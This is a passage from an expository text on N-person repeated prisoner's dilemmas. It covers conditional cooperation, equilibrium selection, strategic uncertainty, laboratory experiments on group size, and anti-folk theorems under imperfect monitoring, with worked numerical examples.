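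This assumes that the patient players know how many of them there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, study large populations in which some players, the "bad apples", may always take the same action. If the bad apples never contribute, these populations cannot sustain voluntary provision of a public good, even though players are not anonymous and can be rewarded or punished individually. Paying contributors doesn't help, but provision becomes possible if non-contributors can be penalized.

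An ordinary player can imitate a bad apple. In a population of 1,000 where each person has a 1% chance of being a bad apple, there will usually be between 4 and 16 of them, so a single imitator is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Taylor's strategies require a threshold that exactly matches the number of cooperators, which would be of little use in such a population.

### Partial cooperation among unequal players

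Taylor's players either cooperate or defect, but Haag and Lagunoff (2007), in *On the size and structure of group cooperation*, let players choose how much to cooperate, so impatient players can cooperate partially. They ask how much cooperation a group can sustain given its members' mix of discount factors.

Their main example, which they develop in a 2002 working paper of the same title, is the game of separate dealings. Each player chooses a level of cooperation p between 0 and 1 and applies it to everyone. Any departure from the agreed levels leads to permanent defection by all. Suppose that the others cooperate at an average level of q. Per partner, a player who stops cooperating saves p[qG + (1 − q)L] in the current round, and once the others stop too, the player loses the benefit of their cooperation, worth q(1 + G) a round. Comparing the two streams of payoffs gives the condition

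p[qG + (1 − q)L] ≤ δq(1 + G)

and hence

p ≤ δ(1 + G)/[G + L(1 − q)/q]

A player can sustain a higher level of cooperation if they are more patient or if the others cooperate more. Haag and Lagunoff measure a group's potential by its maximal average cooperation, which is the highest average cooperation level possible in any subgame perfect equilibrium where each player's level stays constant over time.

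When everyone has the same discount factor, this maximum doesn't depend on the size of the group. With G = 1 and L = 0.5, players in a group of any size can cooperate fully if their discount factor is 0.5 or more. If it is 0.4, they can all cooperate at a level of 0.6.

When discount factors differ, greater inequality with the same average never raises the maximum average level of cooperation and usually lowers it. Pardo (2011) illustrates this in lecture slides on the paper, using two players and payoffs equivalent to G = 1 and L = 0.5. If both have a discount factor of 0.5, they cooperate fully. If one has 0.75 and the other 0.25, the patient player still cooperates fully but the impatient one cooperates only at a level of 0.5, so the average falls to 0.75. The patient player's extra patience adds nothing because nobody can cooperate at a level above 1. If players could choose only full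 cooperation or defection, these two could not cooperate at all.

Similarly, in Taylor's game with 100 players and r = 5, no punishing group of any size can form if the population's average discount factor is below 0.192, however the population is divided into patient and impatient players. Each member of a punishing group of n_B players needs a discount factor of at least 19/(n_B − 1), so the members' discount factors must add up to at least 19n_B/(n_B − 1). This minimum is lowest when all 100 players belong to the group, at about 19.2, or an average of 0.192 per player. If the average is above 0.192, the whole population could cooperate if everyone were equally patient, but may not be able to otherwise.

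The effect of size is more surprising. Haag and Lagunoff enlarge a group by copying it, so that the proportions of patient and impatient people stay the same. Take one player with a discount factor of 0.6 and one with 0.3, again with G = 1 and L = 0.5, and keep doubling the group:

| Players | Level of the patient players | Level of the impatient players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.553 | 0.704 |
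| 4 | 0.981 | 0.546 | 0.764 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.767 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.763 |

In a group of two, the patient player's only partner is impatient. When the group first doubles, to four, one of each patient player's three partners is patient, so the patient players can expect more cooperation and sustain more. The impatient players, who previously dealt only with a patient partner, can expect less cooperation and sustain less. But because they care less about what the others will do later, their cooperation falls by less than the patient players' cooperation rises, and average cooperation increases.

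Increasing the group's size stops raising average cooperation once the patient players cooperate fully. After that, the impatient players continue to reduce their cooperation slightly as the group grows, and the average approaches about 0.759, which is still higher than in the pair. In Pardo's pair, with discount factors of 0.75 and 0.25, the patient player already cooperates fully, so doubling the group lowers the average from 0.75 to about 0.725.

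Haag and Lagunoff prove that enlarging the group raises the average under three conditions. The original group must not be too small, and G must be larger than L, so that defecting against a cooperator gains more than cooperating with a defector loses. The players who don't yet cooperate fully must also have an average discount factor above

[p\*G + (1 − p\*)L]/(1 + G)

where p\* is the group's maximal average cooperation before it grows. Their finding about inequality holds for a wide class of collective action games, but they prove the one about size only for certain prisoner's dilemmas.

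Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that two unequally patient players can gain by trading over time, with the impatient one receiving more in the early rounds and the patient one more later. A group that can arrange such trades may get higher payoffs than it would in any equilibrium with constant levels of cooperation.

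## Which of the many equilibria the players reach

In the example with 100 players, r = 5 and δ = 0.9, universal cooperation is an equilibrium. So is universal defection, and so is cooperation by any 23 conditional cooperators while the other 77 free ride. The conditions on the discount factor determine which patterns can last once everyone expects them, but not which pattern people will come to expect. Taylor recognized this and offered an argument that would settle the question in some cases.

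### An equilibrium that everyone prefers

Taylor reasons that if a game has only one equilibrium, every player will expect it, so it will be the outcome. If there are several and every player prefers the same one to the rest, nobody will expect the others, so the preferred one will be the outcome.

He applies this to two players who consider only tit-for-tat and permanent defection. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.7, a player's total payoffs are:

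| Own strategy | Other player uses tit-for-tat | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.00 | 1.63 |
| Always defect | 5.13 | 2.33 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has become an Assurance game, like the one between the two people with the vegetable patch. Since both players prefer 7.00 to 2.33, Taylor concludes that they will cooperate.

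The weak step in the argument is inferring what the players expect from what they prefer. A player who thinks the other will defect gets 2.33 by defecting and 1.63 by using tit-for-tat. Knowing that both would rather have 7.00 doesn't change that comparison. The player needs some confidence in the other, but not much in this case, because tit-for-tat is the better choice if the other player uses it with a probability of at least 27%. So the conclusion is reasonable for two fairly patient people, even if the argument for it is incomplete.

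A large group needs far more confidence. Suppose that each of the 100 players either requires everyone else's cooperation or always defects, and that one player thinks each of the others is a conditional cooperator with probability p, independently of the rest. Cooperating in round 1 costs this player 0.95. It leads to a payoff of 4 in every later round, worth 36 in round 1, but only if all 99 others cooperate too. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if

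36p⁹⁹ ≥ 0.95

which requires p to be at least 0.964. A player who is 95% sure of each of the others should defect. Everyone still prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, by 4 a round to nothing, and the discount factor of 0.9 is far above the critical value of 0.192.

Taylor himself states the principle behind this objection in a dispute with Russell Hardin. Hardin noticed that when mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, each player also wants the other to stick to it. He thought this gave each of them a "double incentive" to conform. Taylor replied that self-interested players have no reason to conform merely because someone else wants them to. But by the same reasoning, even if everyone wants to reach a particular equilibrium, that gives nobody a reason to play their part in it unless they expect the others to play theirs.

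### Taking turns

The argument also works only if all the players rank the same equilibrium first, and they may not. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting if one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, this is an equilibrium if δ is between 0.25 and 0.667. If δ is lower, the player whose turn it is to cooperate alone does better by defecting for good, and if δ is higher, the player whose turn it is to defect does better by switching to steady cooperation.

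At δ = 0.6, alternation is an equilibrium but mutual tit-for-tat is not. The player who defects first receives 4.69 in total and the other receives 2.81, so both do better than under mutual defection, which gives each player 1.50. Taylor concludes that in such cases the players will probably alternate, and adds that both prefer alternating, in either order, to mutual cooperation.

At δ = 0.6 the two players disagree about which equilibrium is best. The player who has to cooperate first would much prefer mutual cooperation, which is worth 4.50 and is still an equilibrium because grim trigger supports it at any δ of 0.5 or more. Taylor leaves it out because he compares only equilibria built from tit-for-tat, its out-of-step version and permanent defection, assuming that any others would be equivalent to one of these or worse for the players.

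Both players can prefer alternation to mutual cooperation only if y + z is greater than 2x, so that taking turns gives a higher average payoff. If y is 7 instead of 5 and δ is 0.9, alternation is worth 33.2 to the player who defects first and 29.8 to the other, compared with 27 each for mutual cooperation. Both then prefer to take turns, but each wants to defect first. If both defect in the first round, each copies the other's defection for ever and they get 9 apiece. Taylor says that nothing in his model settles who goes first.

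Taylor extends the idea to a group that splits into two equal blocs. In the example with 100 players, everyone has a threshold of 50, and one bloc begins by cooperating while the other begins by defecting. Each member of the first bloc sees only 49 others cooperate in round 1 and so defects in round 2, while each member of the second sees 50 and so cooperates. The blocs continue to swap moves every round, so each player's payoff alternates between 1.50 and 2.50. Taylor finds this perfectly plausible, at least in small groups, and gives three inequalities that he says are necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium.

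These conditions aren't sufficient once there are four or more players. If a member of the second bloc cooperates in round 1 instead of defecting, everyone else sees at least 50 others cooperating, so all 99 of them cooperate in round 2. The deviator can then defect for ever and collect 4.95 a round, because each of the others still sees 98 cooperators, well above the threshold, and keeps cooperating. This deviation is unprofitable only if δ is below about 0.225, but players will cooperate when their turn comes only if δ is at least 0.295. No discount factor meets both requirements, and the same is true for any even number of players above two in the example with shared benefits.

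The blocs can still take turns if they enforce the rota with grim trigger, so that any departure from it ends cooperation permanently. This works whenever δ is at least 0.295. In the original example, taking turns would be wasteful because players would average 2 a round, while universal cooperation would give them 4. Taking turns makes sense when half the group is enough, as when only the first 50 contributions in a round produce any benefit. Players then average 2 a round by taking turns, compared with 1.50 if everyone cooperates.

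### Everyone wants to be left out

Disagreement is even more common when part of the group can cooperate without the rest. With ten players, r = 5 and δ = 0.9, the formula for the punishing group implies that any three or more players can keep cooperating while the others always defect. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 968 of three or more. In general, there are N!/[m!(N − m)!] possible groups of m cooperators among N players. For 23 cooperators out of 100, that is about 2.5 × 10²² groups, each of which can sustain an equilibrium at δ = 0.9.

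The players' shared preferences eliminate many of these, but not all. In a group of three out of ten, each member gets 0.50 a round and each outsider gets 1.50. Everyone would prefer universal cooperation, which gives each player 4. But the one outsider to a group of nine gets 4.50 and would lose from universal cooperation. Eleven of the 968 possibilities survive, namely universal cooperation and the ten groups of nine. Each player most prefers the group of nine that leaves them out.

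Taylor describes the result as a game of Chicken nesting inside the repeated prisoner's dilemma. What defines Chicken, in his account, is that each player has an incentive to commit to defecting before the others do, so that they have to provide the good without that player's help. Three players with r = 2 and δ = 0.9 show how this works. Suppose that before the game starts each can make a binding and visible commitment to defect, and that those who remain cooperate if there are enough of them. Two are enough. A player's total payoffs are then:

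| Others who commit to defecting | Payoff from committing | Payoff from not committing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Committing is a player's best choice if nobody else commits, but a mistake if exactly one other player does. Outside the model, Taylor suggests that whaling came to resemble the game of Chicken after about 1947. He thinks Japan and the Soviet Union were trying to show that they would keep hunting whatever happened, so that other countries would withdraw.

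Some critics predicted a "chaotic" scramble to avoid being left in the cooperating group, and saw no reason why a group of the right size should form. The table partly supports them. If each of the three players commits with a probability of one third, no player can gain by changing their own probability. Cooperation then fails whenever two or more commit, which happens about 26% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 5.33, well below the 9 from universal cooperation.

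Taylor replied that his model contains no commitments, so nobody can derive a stampede from it. Some players may be unable to commit or slower to do so, and cautious players may decide not to risk it. The example gives another reason to doubt that a stampede must follow, because a player who thinks each of the others will commit with a probability above one third does better by remaining available. Fear of a stampede therefore discourages people from joining it, and in this example cooperation among two or three players still emerges about 74% of the time.

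In larger groups, the decision to contribute depends on the chance that the contribution will be needed. Taylor analyzes this for a one-shot game in which a good requires a fixed number of contributions. Suppose that three of ten people must contribute, and that one of them expects each of the other nine to do so with probability 0.25. The chance that exactly two of the nine contribute is about 30%, so this person should contribute only if the good is worth more than 3.3 times the cost. A contribution would probably be useless if this person thought the others much less likely to contribute, and probably unnecessary if this person thought them much more likely to.

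He also suggests that a few altruists could get cooperation started. People who will cooperate only once some others do might join the altruists, and their contributions might then satisfy people with higher thresholds. This could help cooperation start, but someone who joins merely because the altruists contribute may keep contributing even if the other joiners defect, and would then deter nobody from defecting.

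### Measuring strategic uncertainty

These problems all arise because players don't know which equilibrium strategy the others will follow, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) extends earlier work on pairs to groups of any size, showing how patient players have to be for cooperation to be worth the risk.

They use the game of separate dealings from the previous section, with the same scaling, but average each player's payoff over all the other players. In a group of any size, a lone defector therefore gets 1 + G and a lone cooperator gets −L, and the critical discount factor for universal cooperation is still G/(1 + G).

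Now suppose that each of the other N − 1 players uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, independently of the rest. A player who is choosing between the same two strategies can compare them as follows, counting round 1 at full value:

1. Grim trigger brings p − (1 − p)L on average in round 1. Cooperation continues only if all the others use grim trigger, which has probability pᴺ⁻¹, and it is then worth δ/(1 − δ).
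2. Permanent defection brings p(1 + G) on average in round 1 and nothing afterwards.

Grim trigger is at least as good if

pᴺ⁻¹δ/(1 − δ) ≥ pG + (1 − p)L

The right-hand side is the expected cost of cooperating in round 1. It has two parts: the gain the player gives up if a partner cooperates, and the loss the player suffers if a partner defects. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ [pG + (1 − p)L]/[pG + (1 − p)L + pᴺ⁻¹]

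If the player is certain that everyone else uses grim trigger, then p = 1 and the right-hand side is G/(1 + G), the usual critical value. That value takes no account of L, because in an equilibrium nobody expects to cooperate alone. To represent a player with no idea what the others will do, game theorists conventionally set p at one half, following John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's idea of risk dominance. The condition then becomes

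δ ≥ (G + L)/[G + L + (1/2)ᴺ⁻²]

With G = L = 1, the two thresholds are:

| Players, N | Critical discount factor, G/(1 + G) | Risk-based threshold | Expected rounds at the risk-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.970 | 33 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 257 |

In the last column, δ is only the probability of another round. At the critical discount factor, players expect two rounds, whatever the size of the group. Under strategic uncertainty, each additional player roughly doubles the expected number of rounds needed to make cooperation worth the risk. If G rises to 2, the critical discount factor rises to 0.667, and the risk-based threshold rises to 0.75 for two players and 0.997 for nine. If L rises to 2 instead, the risk-based threshold rises by the same amount, but the critical discount factor stays at 0.5.

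In large groups, the threshold depends heavily on both the choice of one half and the assumption of independence. The probability that eight independent coin tosses all come up heads is 1 in 256. But a player might think the others are all alike, so that either all of them cooperate or none do. The threshold would then be 0.667 for any group size. Only observation can show which assumption describes people better.

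### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested the effect of group size on 142 participants in Düsseldorf. Each person played 21 supergames, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine that changed every time. Mutual cooperation always paid 14 points and mutual defection 10. The other payoffs varied between supergames, with G and L both equal to 1 or one of them raised to 2. Participants could change their choice at any moment and could always see what share of their group was cooperating. Each supergame lasted a random length of time, 60 seconds on average.

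In half of the sessions, with 72 participants, people could only cooperate or defect. Their average cooperation rate fell steadily with group size, from 0.572 in pairs to 0.132 in groups of nine. Since the same people played in groups of every size, differences between participants can't explain the fall. The critical discount factor can't explain it either, because it was 0.5 or 0.667 depending on the payoffs and didn't change with group size.

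The gap between small and large groups widened with experience. Between the first seven supergames and the last seven, cooperation rose by about 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three, but larger groups showed no such improvement. Groups of four or more hardly ever had everyone cooperating at once, and nearly all their cooperation disappeared within the first minute. This happened even though participants could always see the number of cooperators, whereas Taylor had expected large groups to fail mainly because members can't keep track of one another.

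Strategic uncertainty predicts the direction of this effect but not its extent. The software worked in steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a discount factor of 0.9983 per step. Cooperation collapsed although this is above both the critical value and the risk-based threshold, even for groups of nine. With G = L = 1, a player in a group of nine needed only to think that each of the others would cooperate with a probability of 45% for cooperation to be worthwhile. In a group of four, 12% was enough.

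Part of the explanation may be that people can't react in a tenth of a second. If a response takes one second, the relevant discount factor is about 0.983, which is too low for a group of nine under strategic uncertainty. But slow reactions don't explain why the prediction fails for groups of four, where the threshold of 0.889 allows a delay of about seven seconds.

Raising the payoff parameter L to 2 also reduced cooperation, although it leaves the critical discount factor unchanged, and raising G to 2 reduced cooperation further. In both cases cooperation was already lower, and group size had a weaker effect on it, with no statistically clear effect at the higher G.

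In the other sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. This let them begin cautiously and raise their contributions as others followed. But cooperation was much lower than with two options, even in pairs, because too few people were willing to raise their contributions first.

Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, used a game closer to the example with shared benefits. They compared groups of two and four, with either a known or a random last round, and varied the return on contributions. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, people in the games with a known end tended to cooperate more when they had two options than when they had ten. Public goods games of this type isolate the effect of group size less well, because a larger group that divides a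 fixed benefit also has a higher critical discount factor.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, examined beliefs more closely. In their game a cooperator earned $20 if everyone else in the group cooperated, while a single defection counted as failure for all the others. Cooperating instead of defecting cost either $9 or $1, whatever the others did. After every round there was a 3/4 chance of another, well above the critical discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1. The cooperation rates below come from the last five of 20 supergames:

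| Players | Cost of cooperating | Risk-based threshold | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.667 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.889 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.471 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.983 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Boczoń and colleagues chose these combinations so that, if beliefs are independent, pairs with the high cost and groups of four with the low cost required the same confidence in each other player, 33%. Cooperation in later rounds was similar in these two combinations and much lower in the other two, which required 69%. Group size clearly made a difference at a given cost, which it would not have done if people had expected the others all to act alike.

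The model predicted first-round choices less well. People cooperated far more often in first rounds when cooperating cost only $1, even if the required confidence was the same. Many of these attempts to cooperate failed. In the groups of ten, no participant ever saw all nine others cooperate in those five supergames.

When groups of four with the high cost could exchange messages before each supergame, first-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to 98.8%, and the rate in later rounds was 80.6%. The payoffs and the discount factor did not change, and nothing bound people to their promises. This is good evidence for a limited version of Taylor's argument, that people reach the equilibrium they all prefer if they can tell one another that they are aiming for it.

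Talk had little lasting effect when the chance of another round was one half, exactly the critical discount factor. First-round cooperation was 30.0%, and it fell to 4.4% in later rounds. Messages can help people choose among equilibria, but they don't sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is too low.

A further treatment recreated the problem of who is left out of the cooperating subgroup. In groups of four with the high cost, two cooperators were enough to give everyone the higher payoffs, so the group had to divide into two contributors and two free riders. Groups succeeded in 25.5% of rounds, compared with 36.0% for ordinary pairs, even though they had more potential contributors. When all four had to cooperate, groups never succeeded. Subgroups can therefore form without any agreement about who belongs to them, but competition to free ride makes them less reliable than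 a pair in which both must contribute.

### Can experiments test the theory?

Taylor's objections that experiments are too short and pay too little would apply to all this evidence. He placed more hope in historical studies, such as John Bowman's work on how American coal producers tried to organize their market between 1880 and 1940.

If a game ends at random, the chance of another round serves as the discount factor, even in a short session. People respond to a random end, although the findings are mixed. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* cites one study that found more cooperation with a random end than with a known one, and another that found no significant difference. It also cites a 2018 survey by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, who concluded that a random end generally increases cooperation and that the effect grows as people gain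 experience.

The objection about payment is stronger. Participants earned between €10 and €18 in Düsseldorf and about $19 on average in the American experiment, while a fishing fleet or a government has far more at stake. Still, low pay can't easily explain why the same people, playing for the same payoffs, cooperated in pairs and defected in groups of nine. Boczoń and colleagues saw similar adjustments when they changed group sizes halfway through a session. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. When pairs became groups of four, it declined gradually and ended at about 17%.

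### Populations of conditional cooperators

Evolutionary models address the choice between equilibria without assuming that players form expectations. N. V. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, studied populations whose members form groups and play a repeated N-person prisoner's dilemma, with strategies that earn higher payoffs becoming more common. Both studies found that reciprocity evolves much less easily in large groups than in pairs.

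Cooperation can be stable once established and yet have no way of becoming established, for a reason closely related to strategic uncertainty. If groups form at random, the share of conditional cooperators in the population takes the place of p, the probability that any given partner will cooperate. Suppose that G = L = 1 and δ = 0.9, and that conditional cooperators require everyone else's cooperation. They earn more than defectors, and so spread through the population, only if pᴺ⁻¹ is greater than 1/9. Otherwise they die out, unless they start exactly at the threshold. The threshold share is about 11% in pairs, 48% in groups of four and 76% in groups of nine.

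Conditional cooperators can overcome this obstacle if they end up in the same groups more often than they would by chance, for example because relatives live near one another. In pairs, a slight tendency is enough: a rare conditional cooperator in the example needs only an 11% chance of having another as a partner. In a group of nine, each of the other eight members would need a 76% chance of being a conditional cooperator, which is hard to reach while the type is rare. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

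Lower thresholds make it easier for cooperation to begin, since conditional cooperators can then benefit from groups that include some defectors. But as conditional cooperators become common, more groups contain more of them than the threshold requires, and a defector in such a group loses nothing by defecting. Defectors then earn more than conditional cooperators and increase again, so the population may settle at a mixture of the two types.

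## Cooperation when defections are hard to observe

All the results so far assume that every player knows exactly how many others cooperated in the last round. Taylor thought this was harder to know in large groups, and he considered it the most serious reason to expect them to cooperate less. His conditional cooperators need to know only how many others cooperated, but if their threshold equals that number exactly, a player who undercounts by even one will defect.

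Suppose that all 100 players contribute, that each contribution has a 1% chance of going unrecorded, and that everyone sees the same record and has no other evidence. The chance of a complete record is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A group that permanently stops contributing after the first missing contribution will probably stop after one round, even though nobody has defected.

### Tolerating some mistakes

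The group can allow for errors by continuing as long as no more than k contributions are missing from the record. Let q be the chance that a round passes this test when everyone contributes, and let d be the amount by which one player's defection lowers that chance. With r = 5, everyone receives 4 a round until cooperation ends and nothing afterwards. Counting the current round at full value, cooperation is therefore worth V = 4 + δqV, or 4/(1 − δq). A defection gains 0.95 now and costs δdV in expected later payoffs, so it doesn't pay if

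δ ≥ 0.95/(4d + 0.95q)

The last column of the table gives the present value of cooperation at δ = 0.9, which would be 36 without errors:

| Missing contributions allowed, k | Chance of passing, q | Effect of one defection, d | Critical discount factor | Value at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.524 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.439 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.181 | 0.594 | 21.0 |
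| 3 | 0.982 | 0.059 | 0.813 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.946 | not an equilibrium |

When nobody made mistakes, tolerance only helped people who defected on purpose, but a little tolerance is worthwhile when mistakes happen. Allowing three missing contributions preserves most of the value of cooperation, and allowing one even lowers the critical discount factor. However, each additional missing contribution allowed makes a defection less likely to have consequences. With four allowed, a defector lowers the chance of continued cooperation by only 1.4 percentage points, which is too little to deter anyone whose discount factor is 0.9.

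A hundred fairly patient people can keep cooperating despite a 1% error rate if they choose the right threshold and all see the same record. If each of them counted separately and made separate mistakes, they would disagree about whether the group had passed the test, and some would stop cooperating while others continued.

### Central monitoring and smaller units

Bendor and Mookherjee compared decentralized reciprocity with central enforcement in an N-person repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that reciprocity quickly loses value when players are uncertain about what the others did. Selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties for particular people, then become relatively more valuable, and a central authority can administer them.

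The arrangement that did best in their model combines reciprocity within small units with selective incentives administered by the centre. This hierarchy is more stable than pure reciprocity and often produces more cooperation than central control alone. Taylor makes a similar point about large organizations with a federal structure, whose local branches may be small enough for conditional cooperation.

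Mistakes cause fewer problems in smaller units. If the 100 players divide into ten units of ten, each unit has a complete record about 90% of the time. But in the example with shared benefits, a punishing group needs more than 20 members, so a unit of ten can't deter defection by threatening to stop contributing. Reciprocity within units needs either a good that mainly benefits the unit or penalties from outside.

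*The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action* corrects a mathematical error in Bendor and Mookherjee's analysis. Members in their model differ in talent, and headquarters replaces untalented members when it detects them. The original solution did not account for the resulting rise in a centrally run group's talent over time. With this correction, central control can produce greater welfare than even a decentralized group that works flawlessly. However, this is an argument for choosing members well, and it has little force where nobody can replace them, as among neighbours or countries.

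### Why the same patience fails in a larger group

In a group of fixed size, noisy observation need not prevent cooperation if the players are patient enough. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes a folk theorem that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 for players who all see the same imperfect signal. The signal can be almost uninformative, because patient players care so much about later rounds that even a slight change in their prospects can outweigh an immediate gain.

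One of the theorem's sufficient conditions is that deviations by different players affect the signal differently, so that the evidence points to one player more than another. A count of contributions doesn't meet this condition, because it falls by one no matter who withholds a contribution.

The theorem also keeps the number of players fixed while δ approaches 1. Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) instead kept δ fixed while the group grew. They found that in large enough groups, players behave almost as they would in a single round. Economists call such results anti-folk theorems. Green and Sabourian assumed directly that a small change in what players do causes only a small change in what the others observe. Fudenberg, Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) derived this from random errors that affect each player separately. So did Nabil al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky, whose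 *Large Nonanonymous Repeated Games* (2001) drops the assumption that payoffs depend only on how many people choose each action.

With errors of this kind, the average player's chance of changing a yes-or-no signal is at most of the order of 1/√N, so this limit is about a tenth as high in a group 100 times as large. A player's largest possible loss in later rounds depends on δ and doesn't grow with the group, so the expected future loss from defecting shrinks towards zero as N grows.

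Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put numbers on this argument using differential privacy, a measure that computer scientists developed to limit what published statistics reveal about any individual. In the simplest case, one player's change of action alters the probability of any observable event by at most γ. With stage-game payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their argument runs as follows:

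1. A defection changes the player's average payoff in later rounds by at most γ.
2. Relative to a payoff in the current round, this is worth at most δγ/(1 − δ).
3. In equilibrium, no player can therefore be giving up more than δγ/(1 − δ) in the current round.

In general, the bound is δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ), where ε allows for proportional changes in probability.

In the example with 100 players, payoffs range from −0.95 to 4.95, and the gain of 0.95 from defecting is about 16% of this range. If γ is 0.001 and δ is 0.9, the bound is 0.9% of the range. Players can randomize, but none can contribute with a probability above 5.6%. If δ is 0.99, this limit rises to 61%. So greater patience helps a given group, but no fixed discount factor is enough if γ keeps falling as the group grows.

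The result also covers private signals, where players see different things. A player's own payoff counts as part of what they observe, so the payoff must also reveal little about any one person. This condition is plausible for a large population sharing a lake, but not for three farmers sharing a dyke.

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) shows that equilibria sustained by retaliation in every finite group may have no counterpart in the limit of infinitely many players. Players in an infinite population cannot detect a single deviation, so they cannot punish it.

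### How much information a group needs

These results depend on noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) point out in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that without noise, one bit of information per round, whether anyone defected, can be enough for a group of any size. If everyone else cooperates, each player's choice determines that bit, just as it does when all Taylor's players have a threshold of N − 1. But when each player has a fixed chance of making a mistake, someone in a large group almost always appears to defect, so the bit is nearly useless.

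Sugaya and Wolitzky work out how patience, group size and information together determine whether cooperation is possible. Let K be the information in each round's signal, measured in bits. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, and one with 1,024 carries at most ten. They consider sequences of games with bounded payoffs and at least some minimum level of independent error for each player. If

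(1 − δ)N/K

grows without limit, the incentives that any Nash equilibrium can provide shrink to nothing for the average player. What matters is how the discount rate, 1 − δ, compares with the number of bits per player, K/N.

A simple case shows where this ratio comes from. Suppose that the group can check ten members per round, chosen at random, and that it expels for good anyone it catches defecting. The ten yes-or-no answers give K = 10. With r = 5, an expelled member loses 4 in every later round, so defecting doesn't pay if

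(10/N) × 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − 5/N

This arrangement works for groups of up to 365 players at δ = 0.9 and up to 3,965 at δ = 0.99. Either a tenfold fall in the discount rate or a tenfold increase in the number of checks allows a group about ten times as large.

Random checks are close to the best use of limited information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a folk theorem holds with random checks if (1 − δ)N log(N)/K approaches zero, so the conditions for success and failure differ only by a factor of log N. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2021), an earlier version of the paper, contains both conditions. The 2026 version measures information by channel capacity, the most that can be learned from a signal about what the players did, which may be much less than the number of possible signals would allow.

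The condition is also stricter than earlier work implied. If the group becomes four times as large and the signal stays the same, the older arguments imply that 1/(1 − δ) must at least double. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it must grow roughly fourfold. They prove this by analyzing incentives over the whole game instead of round by round, a method from their companion paper, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023).

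Taylor's players learn how many of them contributed. For 100 players the count has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, or 0.067 per player. For a million players it carries at most about 20 bits, or 0.00002 per player. Players therefore learn a fair amount from the count in a small group but very little in a large population. Market prices, pollution levels and team output have the same weakness, because a single number reflects everybody's behaviour. Online ratings avoid it because the number of ratings grows with the number of sellers.

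These results describe what happens as groups grow, and they are much less useful for judging a particular group. If the minimum error rate is 1%, the formula for the largest possible incentive contains a constant of about 140, and the formula doesn't rule out anything for a group of 100 players.

The limit also applies to the average player, so a few people in a large population, such as a small punishing group, can still have strong incentives. With an undivided benefit, for example, the four conditional cooperators who can keep contributing in a population of 1,000 need to watch only one another, provided that they can tell one another's contributions from everyone else's.

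### Punishing everyone or punishing one person

Taylor's strategies have another disadvantage in large groups, which more precise counting wouldn't remove. They punish a defection by ending cooperation, which hurts everyone who was benefiting from that cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such collective punishment requires far more patience than punishment aimed at individuals.

The best collective schemes are tests like the one above, in which the group punishes everyone if too few people appear to have cooperated. A good test must rarely fail, or mistakes will soon destroy cooperation. But when it does fail, there must be a reasonable chance that one person's choice decided the result, or nobody will be afraid to defect. In a large group, these requirements conflict. The number of mistakes varies so much from round to round that one more missing contribution hardly affects whether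 the test fails, except at very strict or very lenient thresholds. A very strict threshold ends cooperation almost at once. With a very lenient one, a larger share of failures depend on a single contribution, but failures are so rare that only extraordinarily patient players care about them.

The table applies the earlier calculation to larger groups, again with r = 5 and a 1% chance that a contribution goes unrecorded. For each size, it uses the number of missing contributions that gives the lowest critical discount factor. The last column treats δ as the chance of another round:

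| Players, N | Missing contributions allowed | Critical discount factor | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.439 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.854 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 124 | 0.999 | about 940 |
| 100,000 | about 1,250 | almost exactly 1 | more than 10¹⁵ |

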